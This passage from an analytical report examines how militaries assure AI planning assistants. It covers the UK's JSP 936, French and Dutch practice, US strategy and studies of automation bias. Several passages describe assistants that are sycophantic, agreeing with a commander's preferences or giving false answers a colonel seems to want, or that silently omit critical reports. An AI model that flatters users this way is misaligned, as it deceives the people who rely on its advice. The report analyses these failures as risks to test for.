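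The ministry does not choose between 100 and 300, and declines to provide a scale of dependability. Civilian officials take a similar approach. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a review of 37 British and EU documents on assuring AI, found that the documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

### Who answers for the assistant

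Each major organisation within the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on these officers' first year, lists 17 organisations that have done so, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. A RAISO makes sure the organisation has suitable procedures and training, and a way to escalate serious risks. Every year, the organisation's executive board must also send a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, with auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

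RAISOs "do not act as developers, testers, or certifiers". The Army could submit an accurate statement about its procedures even if nobody had measured how often the corps' assistant omits a report.

Risk owners, who answer for particular risks, must decide throughout the system's life whether there is enough evidence to justify staff's reliance on it. At the corps, the risk owner might be the project's senior responsible owner during development and a commander afterwards. The Army would have to decide, because the ministry lets each organisation assign most roles. The Army should also name an assurer.

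For projects that are large or carry significant ethical risk, the Army should also appoint an ethics manager and arrange independent ethics assurance. Neither is mandatory, so a project team in the corps could end up checking its own work.

When British forces use AI developed abroad, the RAISO or a delegate must be satisfied that it meets UK policy. This includes providing an ethics assurance statement. NATO MSS is American software, and JSP 936 applies to all MOD staff, including end users. On a strict reading, somebody in Britain should have produced that statement before British officers began using Maven. The ministry could reply that the user is NATO, not the UK. The directive doesn't settle this, so a British assurer at Norfolk should ask whether the statement exists.

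### Who may approve which risk

The team must assess the assistant's ethical risks at the start, and again whenever the assistant's scope or outputs change enough to affect those risks. The team combines likelihood and impact into one rating, which determines who can approve the system.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second Permanent Under Secretary, or ministers by exception |
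| Major | A ministry-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate the decision |

This is much clearer than anything NATO has published, but it has a weakness that matters for AI advice. The rating depends on the residual risk, which the team calculates by assuming that the controls are "in place and working as intended".

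Suppose the team rates the danger of a missed warning as major, then adds a control that requires a staff officer to compare every summary with the original reports. This would lower the risk rating to moderate, and the Army could approve the assistant without going to a ministry-wide committee. But automation bias is one of the main reasons such checks fail. Before the team lowers the rating, it should run a trial to measure how many planted omissions officers catch.

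AI that contributes to the use of force needs special attention, as does AI that is novel or contentious. If the ethical risk of such a use is high enough, the team must refer it to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which sets the ministry's AI policy. An assistant that proposes targets could easily qualify for referral. If a system is causing severe harm, its users must halt it safely until the risk is under control.

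The ministry planned to publish more detailed guidance on the assessment in a second part of JSP 936, which it was writing in 2024. A risk assessment toolkit now exists as part of this guidance, but the public cannot currently see it, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page created with the ministry's science laboratory. *The UK's AI Principles*, on the same site, recommends that teams start with the ministry's library of past AI projects and then try a five-question primer. The library should save the corps some work, but a team in a hurry might copy an old rating.

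### From requirements to test results

After the first risk assessment, the team works through the system's life cycle. The directive is clearer about what each stage should produce than about who has to accept that output.

| Stage | Main record | Who uses or accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan with steps for meeting the five principles | Nobody named |
| Requirements | Hazard analysis and performance requirements | Safety staff for the wider system receive any new hazards |
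| Data | Origin of the data, with separate sets for training, testing and verification | A separate team uses the verification set |
| Model | Assumptions, known errors and weaknesses | Risk owner, before anyone reuses the model |
| Verification and validation | Test results across the intended conditions | Risk owner |
| Transfer into service | Approved conditions of use and accountability arrangements | RAISO of the organisation that receives the system |

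Requirements are harder to check in AI than in ordinary software, where engineers can trace each one to the code that meets it. If the corps had a conventional program to compare every vehicle's weight with every bridge's limit, a reviewer could find the lines that do so. A language model has no such lines, so the team must instead demonstrate that its training method and data together meet the intent of the requirement. If the risk is major or higher, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

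A corps that buys a finished model can still control the verification data, even though it had no say in the training. It could collect messages from past exercises, leave in the staff's abbreviations and mistakes, and plant contradictions in the messages. It should keep this set away from the supplier, because a high score means little if the model has already been trained on the answers.

Testers must cover the whole range of intended conditions, including realistic edge cases, and show that the system behaves safely outside it. If the corps plans to use the assistant only for land operations in Europe, testers might ask it how to clear mines from a harbour. A safe assistant would warn the planner that the question is outside its approved use, so it would fail the test if it confidently produced a plan.

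The team must also analyse any differences between the test environment and the real one. A trial on a laptop with 50 tidy documents would be weak evidence of how the assistant would perform on a classified network with thousands of messy ones, some of which the user cannot open. Once the assistant is in service, the corps must monitor its performance. The directive has a separate section on human/AI teams, which covers training and the division of tasks.

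### What the supplier has to show

AI from an outside supplier must meet the same standard of confidence as AI that the ministry develops itself. The Army must require the supplier to demonstrate its competence, and must ask for convincing arguments about any third-party software in the product. If the supplier's evidence is insufficient, the Army may have to arrange extra assurance itself.

The data requirement is probably the hardest for a commercial language model to meet. It calls for a record of the origin of all data used to train and test the system, and of that data's compliance with the law and MOD's ethical policy. Developers train these models on enormous quantities of text, and few would give the Army a complete record. The corps would therefore have to tailor the requirement, and its risk owner would have to accept that nobody in the headquarters knows everything the model was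 trained on.

The Defence AI Centre, the ministry's technical hub for AI, has since published a handbook that specifies the paperwork in more detail. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes its templates for model cards, which are short documents on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A system card covers the same points for the whole product and its surroundings. The handbook also sets out which evidence the team needs and when to refer a problem to the RAISO. Its section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

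The system card is more valuable to the corps than the model card. A supplier can fill in a model card without knowing anything about the corps, but the system card should cover which documents the assistant can search, who uses it and what they do with its answers.

Contracts are a weak point. The senior officers' report describes a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that recent reforms have made British procurement faster without necessarily dealing with what is distinctive about AI. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* uses a fictional case to show how a supplier's limits on the use of its product can conflict with operational needs. The corps would want to discover such limits before it signs the contract.

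### How much assurance is enough

The directive's final section, on assurance, is short and deliberately general. The ministry considers it impossible to prescribe how to resolve every difference between AI and ordinary software. It calls the resulting uncertainty "assurance risk", and the team must not adopt the AI if this risk is too great. This is one of the strongest rules in JSP 936, but the ministry leaves it to others to decide what level of risk is too great.

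The section also contains two arguments a team could use in the assistant's favour. One is that some systems can tolerate individual errors if the overall outcome is acceptable. This argument holds for spelling mistakes in a draft but not for a missed minefield, because correct summaries elsewhere would not make up for it.

The other argument is that the AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. In the ministry's example, an AI that plans routes should carry no greater risk of failure than the humans who planned them before. This standard is fair but harder to meet than it seems, because the corps would first have to measure how often its own officers miss a critical report.

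The directive requires most of the contents of an assurance case, such as hazard analyses and test evidence, but not the case itself. The corps should write one anyway, because without it the risk owner will have records but no explanation of why they justify relying on the assistant.

Britain's military aviation regulator has been more explicit about the limits of testing. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) covers safety-related AI in military aircraft and air traffic control, though the regulator suggests its principles may be useful elsewhere. The regulator considers testing an AI system in all foreseeable operating conditions infeasible, and warns that such testing can't replace careful development. It says teams should acknowledge that the AI may behave abnormally and design the rest of the system to limit the damage.

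For early uses of machine learning in aircraft, the regulator recommends models that stay fixed after training, and suggests surrounding them with conventional software that keeps the system within safe bounds. The corps could adopt both ideas. A simple program could reject any plan that sends a 60-tonne tank over a bridge with a 40-tonne limit, but it couldn't detect that the assistant had chosen a bridge because the commander seemed to like it.

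The aviation system also has the advantage of a regulator. A team that wants to put AI in a certified aircraft should ask the regulator to agree to its assurance approach. JSP 936 names no equivalent regulator for planning software, so the corps' risk owner has to judge the approach without one.

### How implementation has gone

The ministry's own report from October 2025 describes implementation as being at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and a minority were not yet using AI. The report credits JSP 936 with giving project teams more confidence and helping companies understand what the ministry wants.

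The most significant problem in all the RAISOs' statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Imperial College London likewise identifies a lack of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure for assuring AI at scale as one of the most critical barriers to adopting AI in British defence and security. This shortage undermines the most important part of the directive, because a risk owner who must judge whether 300 planted reports are enough needs access to somebody who understands the question.

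The report is also a self-assessment. It omits how many systems went through an ethical risk assessment, how many went to ministers, and whether anyone rejected one. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and for transparency about implementation. The directive already requires testing, but it is an internal order that the ministry enforces on itself. Greater transparency would help outsiders check whether the testing takes place.

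The ministry's leaders want staff to adopt AI faster. In June 2026 they announced a taskforce whose four priorities include AI for intelligence and for planning. MOD's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), their letter to staff, calls for a cultural shift away from "scepticism and occasional use". This wording is unfortunate because staff scepticism is one of the controls. The leaders also promise to work with the government's AI Security Institute on ways to evaluate any model quickly for any task, which would help the corps a great deal if it succeeds.

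The leaders also promised to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI, but did not mention JSP 936. It is unclear whether they meant to revise the directive, add to it or replace it. The ministry had undertaken to review it at least every two years. Version 1.1 dates from November 2024, so a review was due by November 2026, but no later version appears to have been published by early December. The ministry may have completed a review without changing the text, or revised it without publishing the new version, so anyone working on a British system should ask which version is in force.

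### An aiming point

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence*, published in June 2026, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the difficulties of applying the directive. They used a structured interpretive review to analyse its requirements and group the practical challenges into eight themes, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the interaction between people and AI, and ethics. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they conclude that JSP 936 is a foundation for governance, but that applying it effectively will take better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities.

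Reviewing the text is a good way to find requirements that are hard to apply, but it cannot show how often project teams fail to meet them. Still, the corps' assistant would face all three problems. Its risk owner has no threshold for adequate evidence, and its risk rating may depend on an officer's check that nobody has tested. The team also has to balance the five ethical principles against each other and against military needs, and the ministry offers no formula for this.

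The ministry anticipated much of this criticism. In the directive's cover note, it called JSP 936 "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. It said that teams that could not yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and "plan a route to compliance".

This was an honest and sensible position in November 2024. Waiting for perfect tools would have left projects with no directive, and the ministry has since produced a risk toolkit and a handbook. But the note sets no deadline, so a team could still be working towards compliance years after the assistant entered service. The shortage of qualified people is also harder to fix than a missing template.

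The corps can set its own deadline for each requirement it cannot meet. It could record what evidence is missing, who will obtain it, and the date on which planners will stop using the assistant if the evidence is still missing.

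## Doctrines of other European states and the change in US policy

A project team can learn from Britain's directive who must approve a risky system. The main public texts on French and Dutch military AI contain nothing as clear, although both countries already give their staff language models.

The French armed forces minister issued an AI strategy in January 2024 as an instruction to the whole ministry, to speed up the use of AI. The fullest French text on how to use AI safely is the defence ethics committee's *Avis sur l’usage des technologies d’intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, an undated opinion written after the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The Dutch text, *DefGPT*, is an entry in the Algorithm Register, the government's public list of algorithms, and describes only the defence ministry's language model of that name.

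For the other six states, the table shows international texts that each has accepted. The commitments in these texts are a minimum, since the states' own strategies and orders may be stricter. An assurer should ask the relevant ministry for those national documents.

| State | Text and date | Does it bind? | Who approves a system | Testing | Names decision support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Ethics committee's opinion, after June 2024 | No, it advises the minister | "Those responsible", no post named | For defined uses, repeated as the system and its uses change | Yes |
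| Netherlands | Register entry for DefGPT, August 2026 | No, it describes one system | Nobody named | Privacy assessment only | Only as a general benefit of AI |
| Germany, Italy, Finland | *Pathways to Action*, February 2026 | No | Left to each state | Results tied to defined uses | Yes |
| Spain | *Pathways to Action*, and NATO's principles of 2021 | Chief of defence calls NATO's principles mandatory | Left to Spain | Within defined uses, throughout service | Yes, in *Pathways to Action* |
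| Poland, Estonia | NATO's principles, October 2021 | Political commitment | Left to each state | Within defined uses, throughout service | Not by name, but they cover all AI |

Suppose French, Spanish and Polish officers at Eurocorps, the multinational headquarters in Strasbourg, share a planning assistant. An assurer can reasonably ask for test results that match the way they use it, because all three countries have accepted that idea in some form. It is harder to find someone who is obliged to produce the results. The Spanish officer can cite a chief of defence who calls NATO's principles mandatory, while the French officer has only a non-binding opinion and the Polish officer a political commitment. None of these texts identifies the post that accepts the evidence, so Eurocorps would have to name one itself, preferably before the first trial.

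### France's AI agency

The French defence ministry (Ministère des Armées) put support for decisions and planning first on the list of priority areas in its 2019 strategy, well before chatbots became popular. The ministry later counted more than 400 uses of AI, from simple ideas to products already in service, according to its *L'IA enjeux de défense*.

The French government created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024 to give the ministry sovereign control of the technology. An instruction from the Ministère des Armées (2024) attaches the agency to the minister. AMIAD oversees a three-year agreement with Mistral AI, the French company whose models NATO uses in Maven. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* describes the agreement's purpose as providing secure tools for staff work, data and operational decisions.

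French staff also have a general-purpose assistant called GenIAl.intradef, which the Ministère des Armées introduced gradually after a trial of several months. A trial that long could have produced useful error rates, and an assurer should ask whether anyone recorded them.

In June 2026 France's armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared defence AI an "essential security interest", which under EU law lets the ministry use exceptional purchasing procedures. According to the Ministère des Armées' *La France désigne l’intelligence artificielle de défense comme intérêt essentiel de sécurité* (2026), purchases could take weeks instead of months when necessary. AMIAD is responsible for implementation.

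It is unclear whether a planning assistant counts as defence AI. The ministry defines the term as AI built into systems that allow the use or suppression of force, which fits a missile battery better than a program that drafts supply plans. But Vautrin called the decision crucial for intelligence and the conduct of operations.

The announcement covers purchasing and does not mention testing. Fast purchasing can be compatible with testing if the headquarters prepares early. Eurocorps could have its test reports and a passing score ready before it chooses a supplier, and testing a new product might then take only a few days. If the headquarters starts preparing after it has signed the contract, the faster purchase will probably leave less time for testing.

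### The French ethics committee

The minister appoints the committee's 18 members, who include officers, doctors, lawyers and researchers. Under the committee's testing requirement, each system should have defined uses and be tested, verified and validated for them, and the ministry should repeat those checks as often as the stakes warrant. This requirement is close to NATO's principle of reliability.

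The opinion is more useful on the relationship between officers and software. One of the committee's examples is a system that helps choose an operation plan by simulating how each option would fare against the enemy's possible moves. The committee insists that people decide whether to accept the risk. It also wants them trained not to accept the software's results uncritically, in other words to avoid automation bias.

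Its most original recommendation is that the forces treat an officer's doubts about the software as legitimate. An officer may trust experience, intuition or a conversation with colleagues more than the software and decide differently. The committee expects a commander who is not sure to check whenever possible. This is valuable in a headquarters, where a captain who questions a draft at midnight delays everyone else. A planner at Eurocorps could cite the opinion to justify spending an hour reading the original reports.

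However, this protection works only if someone has doubts. If a general believes a bridge will hold and a sycophantic assistant agrees, the general has no reason to check. The committee did not propose a remedy.

The committee also wants decision-support tools to be robust enough to offer reliable "reflex solutions" to a commander who is mentally overloaded. This is reasonable, since a headquarters under missile attack has little time to deliberate, but an overloaded commander is also the least able to notice a bad answer. This use therefore needs much stronger evidence than drafting a plan overnight does, and the trials should include tired people working against the clock. The committee's recommendation to study how people use these systems in real conditions, including degraded ones, would support such trials.

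The committee does not consider AI a weapon in itself, but thinks that some uses of AI can count as means or methods of warfare under Article 36, the treaty rule on reviewing new weapons. It recommends a legal review from start to finish when the forces build AI into a system, especially one that identifies, classifies or fires. French procedure also provides for another review of a weapon in service if a change to the weapon or to doctrine could undermine the earlier review. If the Eurocorps assistant began to propose targets, its assurer would have a good argument for a review, though the argument would be weaker for an assistant that only compares supply routes.

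### Arcadia and the Berthier language model

France intends its command system, Arcadia, to be an alternative to Maven. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that the French are developing it with Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. Arcadia builds on Artemis, a ministry project that uses AI to process large amounts of defence data. The French Army has also developed a language model for staff officers, named Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff.

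The Army tried Arcadia during Dacian Fall, an exercise in Romania, and Orion 26 in France. It then scheduled the system for CWIX, a NATO exercise held in Poland in June 2026 to test interoperability, or whether allied systems can work together. Arcadia could do well on such a test by correctly receiving a Polish brigade's position, even if it then gave the brigade bad advice.

Interoperability has also been the main technical dispute about Maven. General Justel, the French critic of Maven, argues that Arcadia meets the standards of Federated Mission Networking, NATO's common rules for linking national systems, while Maven has not integrated them. Palantir replied that Maven complies with the "principles" of those rules and that the company is working with NATO towards official certification. Both accounts could be accurate, because a product can follow a standard's principles before it is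 certified. Certification would matter a great deal to Eurocorps, which has to connect French, German and Polish units, but it would not show whether either system gives good advice.

Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *France prepares Ukraine-inspired ‘kill web’ for battlefield awareness* that Arcadia will include a "kill web" in addition to its planning tools. A tool that helps soldiers see the battlefield and one that drafts a campaign plan have different users and fail in different ways, so they need separate evidence. An assurer should therefore reject any claim that Arcadia as a whole "has been tested".

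France still has time to gather evidence of Arcadia's error rates. Lausson (2026), in *Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines*, reports that the ministry presented Arcadia to the press in September 2026 and that it will not enter service before the end of 2027. France plans to offer it to European partners, and some have expressed interest. Before committing, they could ask to see error rates for Arcadia's summaries, which NATO has not published for Maven.

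### DefGPT in the Netherlands

DefGPT is available across the Dutch defence ministry. Staff use it to summarise and classify texts, search for information, and draft documents or code. The Algorithm Register lists the underlying model as GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from the American company OpenAI. The ministry runs the model on its own computers without an internet connection. The ministry has not trained it further but has connected it to internal sources of information.

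This is a sensible way to protect secrets, and the Dutch deserve credit for publishing it. But the only assessment listed is a data protection impact assessment, which covers risks to personal data. DefGPT could protect all the personal data in a file and still omit the most important sentence from its output. The ministry's safeguard against such omissions is a person who assesses the output, but the entry does not specify how carefully that person checks it or how much time they have.

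Running the model in-house also doesn't reveal how OpenAI made it. The company has not specified its training sources, so testers would need new test material of their own.

The ministry deletes DefGPT chats after a time, which is good for privacy but could hinder an investigation. If a Dutch planner copies a wrong fuel figure from DefGPT into an order and a convoy runs out of fuel three weeks later, the chat might already be gone. The ministry also logs use of the system, so an assurer should ask whether those logs include enough to reconstruct the answer.

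The register gives November 2024 as DefGPT's starting date, but OpenAI did not release GPT-OSS until August 2025. The ministry must therefore have changed the model at least once, and users who learned an earlier model's weaknesses may not know those of the current one.

The entry places DefGPT under "organisation and business operations". That category suits minutes and letters, but a planner can just as easily paste in ten reports about a river crossing. Information-driven operations are one of the ministry's ambitions for 2035, so people will probably want to use such tools for more than office work. The Dutch government could follow the advice it endorsed in *Pathways to Action* by listing the operational uses for which it has tested DefGPT. Any other operational use would need a test first.

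### The Pentagon's new strategy

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called, issued an AI strategy. Unlike the European texts, it requires its staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", a mismatch between how a system behaves and what people want from it.

The strategy is an order from the secretary, and decision support is one of its main subjects. It sets up seven leading projects, including Agent Network, which will develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, GenAI.mil, is to give three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial models at every classification level.

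Four provisions would change an assurer's work:

- The department wants to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying them.
- The strategy includes testing, certification and permission to operate among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers". A monthly board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
- Measures of use and of effect on the mission will largely determine which AI projects get more money.
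- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so a supplier's own limits will no longer restrict what the forces do with a model.

The 30-day target is plausible for automated testing, because a well-prepared team can run thousands of questions through a new model overnight. Trials with people take longer, because testers have to find planners, give them realistic work and compare their plans with and without the software. The deadline therefore puts the most pressure on tests of how officers respond to the software's advice.

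Measuring use is a more serious problem. An officer who accepts every draft without reading it may use the assistant more than a colleague who checks each one, and both may produce plans that look finished. A project could therefore earn more money because its users have automation bias, unless the measure of effect on the mission catches the resulting errors.

The strategy's objectivity requirement could help an assurer. The department rejects models whose "ideological 'tuning'" prevents them from giving objectively truthful answers, and it ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. The passage targets diversity policies, but a model that gives a colonel a false answer because the colonel seems to want it is not objective either. A benchmark would detect this if it included the flip rate, but not if it tested only for political slant.

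### What the White House memorandum requires

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum and covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Its four pillars are faster adoption, adapting commercial technology, assurance and accountability.

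The assurance pillar is stricter than one would expect from the January strategy. Agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must establish rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Controllability includes the ability to monitor and correct a system's results, a requirement that fits an AI adviser well. Commanders remain accountable for meeting the memorandum's obligations on civil liberties and lawful use.

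The White House defines "steerable" in terms of the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. The term needs careful interpretation, because a sycophantic assistant might score very well if testers measured only how readily it does what its user wants.

The memorandum also required a policy for governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, by 3 September. Standard test methods and a training curriculum that covers the limits of AI were due within 120 days, by 3 October. The government must also plan a test range for national security uses of AI, if funding is available. White House officials review the test methods before publication, and some may be classified. A European assurer with an American colleague should ask whether the methods exist and whether allies can see them.

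Agencies must also make sure that no company can disable a system the forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though an agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents all this as a way to get the best AI to the forces while ensuring responsible use. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that the memorandum removes guardrails and gives "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. EPIC is mostly concerned with people's rights, not the quality of military advice. A careful American officer can use the memorandum to protect that quality. If a project manager calls a test a blocker, the officer can reply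 that a later order from the president requires rigorous testing.

### Whether slow adoption is the greater danger

American officials believe the armed forces have been too cautious about adopting AI. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the department historically used too little of it, according to Annett and Giordano in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The White House blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption while competitors kept deploying their own systems.

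There is a good argument for approving new models quickly. If an enemy staff can revise its plan in an hour and an allied staff needs a day, the delay may lead to deaths that won't appear in any safety report. An older model may also make more mistakes than its replacement, in which case a six-month safety review exposes a headquarters' planners to six months of avoidable errors.

The argument depends on evidence that the new model is better at the job in question. A model can improve at mathematics and programming while becoming more prone to agreeing with its user. If nobody tests the model on that job, the headquarters cannot know whether it has avoided errors or added some.

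The European case for demonstrable safety rests on responsibility. The French ethics committee wants a person to accept or refuse the risk of following a system's advice, which a commander can't do meaningfully without some idea of how large the risk is. A Eurocorps commander also answers to several governments, and urgency would be a poor justification to give the Spanish parliament after an accident. A ministry can also abuse this argument by spending months producing forms that nobody uses to improve the system.

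The value of a delay depends on what the headquarters learns from it. It is worth waiting a week for tests that reveal that an assistant drops one critical report in 20, but not six months for a signature from someone who never looks at the results. Eurocorps could also let planners use a new assistant for low-risk drafts at once, but wait for test results before letting them use it to compare courses of action.

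### Whether the transatlantic contrast holds

In the November 2026 paper *Europeanising NATO: Artificial Intelligence*, the International Centre for Defence and Security, a think tank in Tallinn, argues that the United States discarded many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy (ICDS, 2026). The paper describes a cultural gap in which Washington increasingly puts speed first and rejects regulatory constraints, while Europe concentrates on safe, transparent and accountable use.

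The Pentagon's strategy supports this view. It treats testing as a possible obstacle and states that slowness is the greater risk, less than three years after the United States promised rigorous testing in its 2023 declaration. None of the European texts in the table makes a comparable statement.

The White House memorandum fits the contrast less well. ICDS describes it as a call for faster adoption and for protecting models from Chinese influence, but the memorandum also orders agencies to test their systems and write standard test methods. Those orders may have little effect if the Pentagon's culture does not change, but they are more specific than NATO's wish to develop a baseline recommendation on testing.

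Europe is also less cautious than the contrast suggests. France wants AI purchases to take only weeks, and British defence leaders have urged staff to abandon their scepticism. Even the French ethics committee worries that the length of the EU's AI Act could make European research and industry fall behind and leave the forces with only "other people's AI". It also warns that civilian rules could spread to the ministry's administrative AI and slow operations. ICDS also wants European allies to move faster, provided they do so coherently and safely.

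European and US leaders therefore differ clearly in what they tell staff to worry about, but it is much less certain that the two sides differ in how well they test AI advice. The Netherlands lists a privacy assessment for DefGPT, and the public reports on Arcadia's trials contain no error rates. A European headquarters' principles alone don't show that it is safer than an American one.

For an assurer, the think tank's most useful point is that European governments assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would keep complying with the principles both sides had agreed. Buyers of decision-support systems may be tempted to assume the same. After January 2026, a European buyer should write the tests it wants into its contract with a US supplier and ask to see the results. It would be wise to do the same with a French supplier.

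## How AI advice misleads staff

The two most important failures to test for in a contract for an AI adviser are automation bias in the staff and sycophancy in the software. Researchers have tested automation bias on cadets and military personnel, and the results are more encouraging than most warnings suggest. They have measured sycophancy almost entirely in civilian chatbots, and many of the results are alarming.

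### How often cadets followed wrong advice

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. They could tell by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail, and had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some recommendations were wrong. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

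On the easier pictures, where anyone could check the advice against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong AI advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

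Both groups much more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct AI advice, which cadets did in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, although some of these people may simply have been confident in their first answer. Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down.

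The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public hardly distinguished between the two. A good officer should respond to information about testing as the cadets did, but this means that a loose description of the testing, like that of Maven's accreditation, can mislead even careful users.

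### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI probably helped the cadets, but they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public, and they took part three years later, when more people had used AI. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences, but not for everything that leads someone to choose a military academy. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, concluded in Defense One (2026) only that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective".

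A little training may be worse than none. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had earlier given the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers follow the same pattern, an hour's introduction to a new assistant could make them trust it more without helping them spot its mistakes.

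A better assistant may also make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied.

Suppose an AI assistant at Brunssum omits a critical warning from 5 in every 100 summaries, and wary planners catch half of the omissions. About 25 warnings are then lost in every 1,000 summaries. A better assistant omits a warning from only 1 summary in 100, but the planners now rarely check and catch only one omission in ten, so about nine warnings are lost in every 1,000 summaries. The better assistant is still safer, but the human check now adds very little protection, and an assurer who counts it as a strong safeguard will underestimate the remaining risk.

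The cadets' task also differs from staff work because they could check a wing in seconds, while a planner might need an hour to check a summary of ten reports. The experiment measured only whether people followed wrong advice and could not measure what they missed when the software failed to raise an alert.

A 2026 article in War on the Rocks argues against relying on human judgement because AI can filter out options before staff see them. The article calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, in which people overvalue an option they can see. It offers no measurements, but it identifies a real limit of training, since scepticism cannot help an officer weigh a report that never appeared on the screen.

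### Israeli personnel and strike decisions

In a larger and more realistic study, "Black Box Warfare", Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants received information from either the AI system or human intelligence officers, then decided whether to approve strikes. Schneier (2026) reproduces the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support*.

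Participants in one study were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people rather than AI, especially if many civilians were likely to be harmed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that legal scholars repeat the assumption of automation bias so often that it may become conventional wisdom before anyone has tested it. He also warns that the strike experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

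People may behave differently in an experiment, where nobody dies and researchers are watching. The paper cites reports from Gaza that many operators approved targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting about operators' haste was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, an assurer should read the standing orders as well as test the users, because a sceptical officer can do little if the procedure is to approve anything above a certain score.

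The gap between AI and human sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information about the recommendation. The researchers also believe that such explanations led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. But greater trust is an improvement only when the advice is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can make misplaced trust more likely.

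The findings may not apply to most staff work either. An officer who approves a strike knows that lives depend on it, but a port's capacity is one of hundreds of numbers in a draft, and people may be less suspicious of a number that seems unimportant.

### Wargames with AI-assisted staffs

In two exercises at the US Army War College, groups used AI for more complicated work. In July 2025, a team of staff officers used Donovan, a Scale AI assistant that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network, in a game about operations in the Pacific. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed and received a plan that looked valid but ignored limits on resources.

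The players discovered the problem about thirty minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf believe that the draft had anchored the team, fixing the starting point for everyone's thinking, and that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. The organisers had discouraged the team from using AI at the outset because of earlier experiments, but holding the software back for a while did not prevent the problem.

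In the other exercise, student strategists had to propose American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. The scenario did not mention Taiwan, the students left it out of their papers, and the AI did not bring it up. The facilitator noticed the omission because earlier classes had usually discussed the island.

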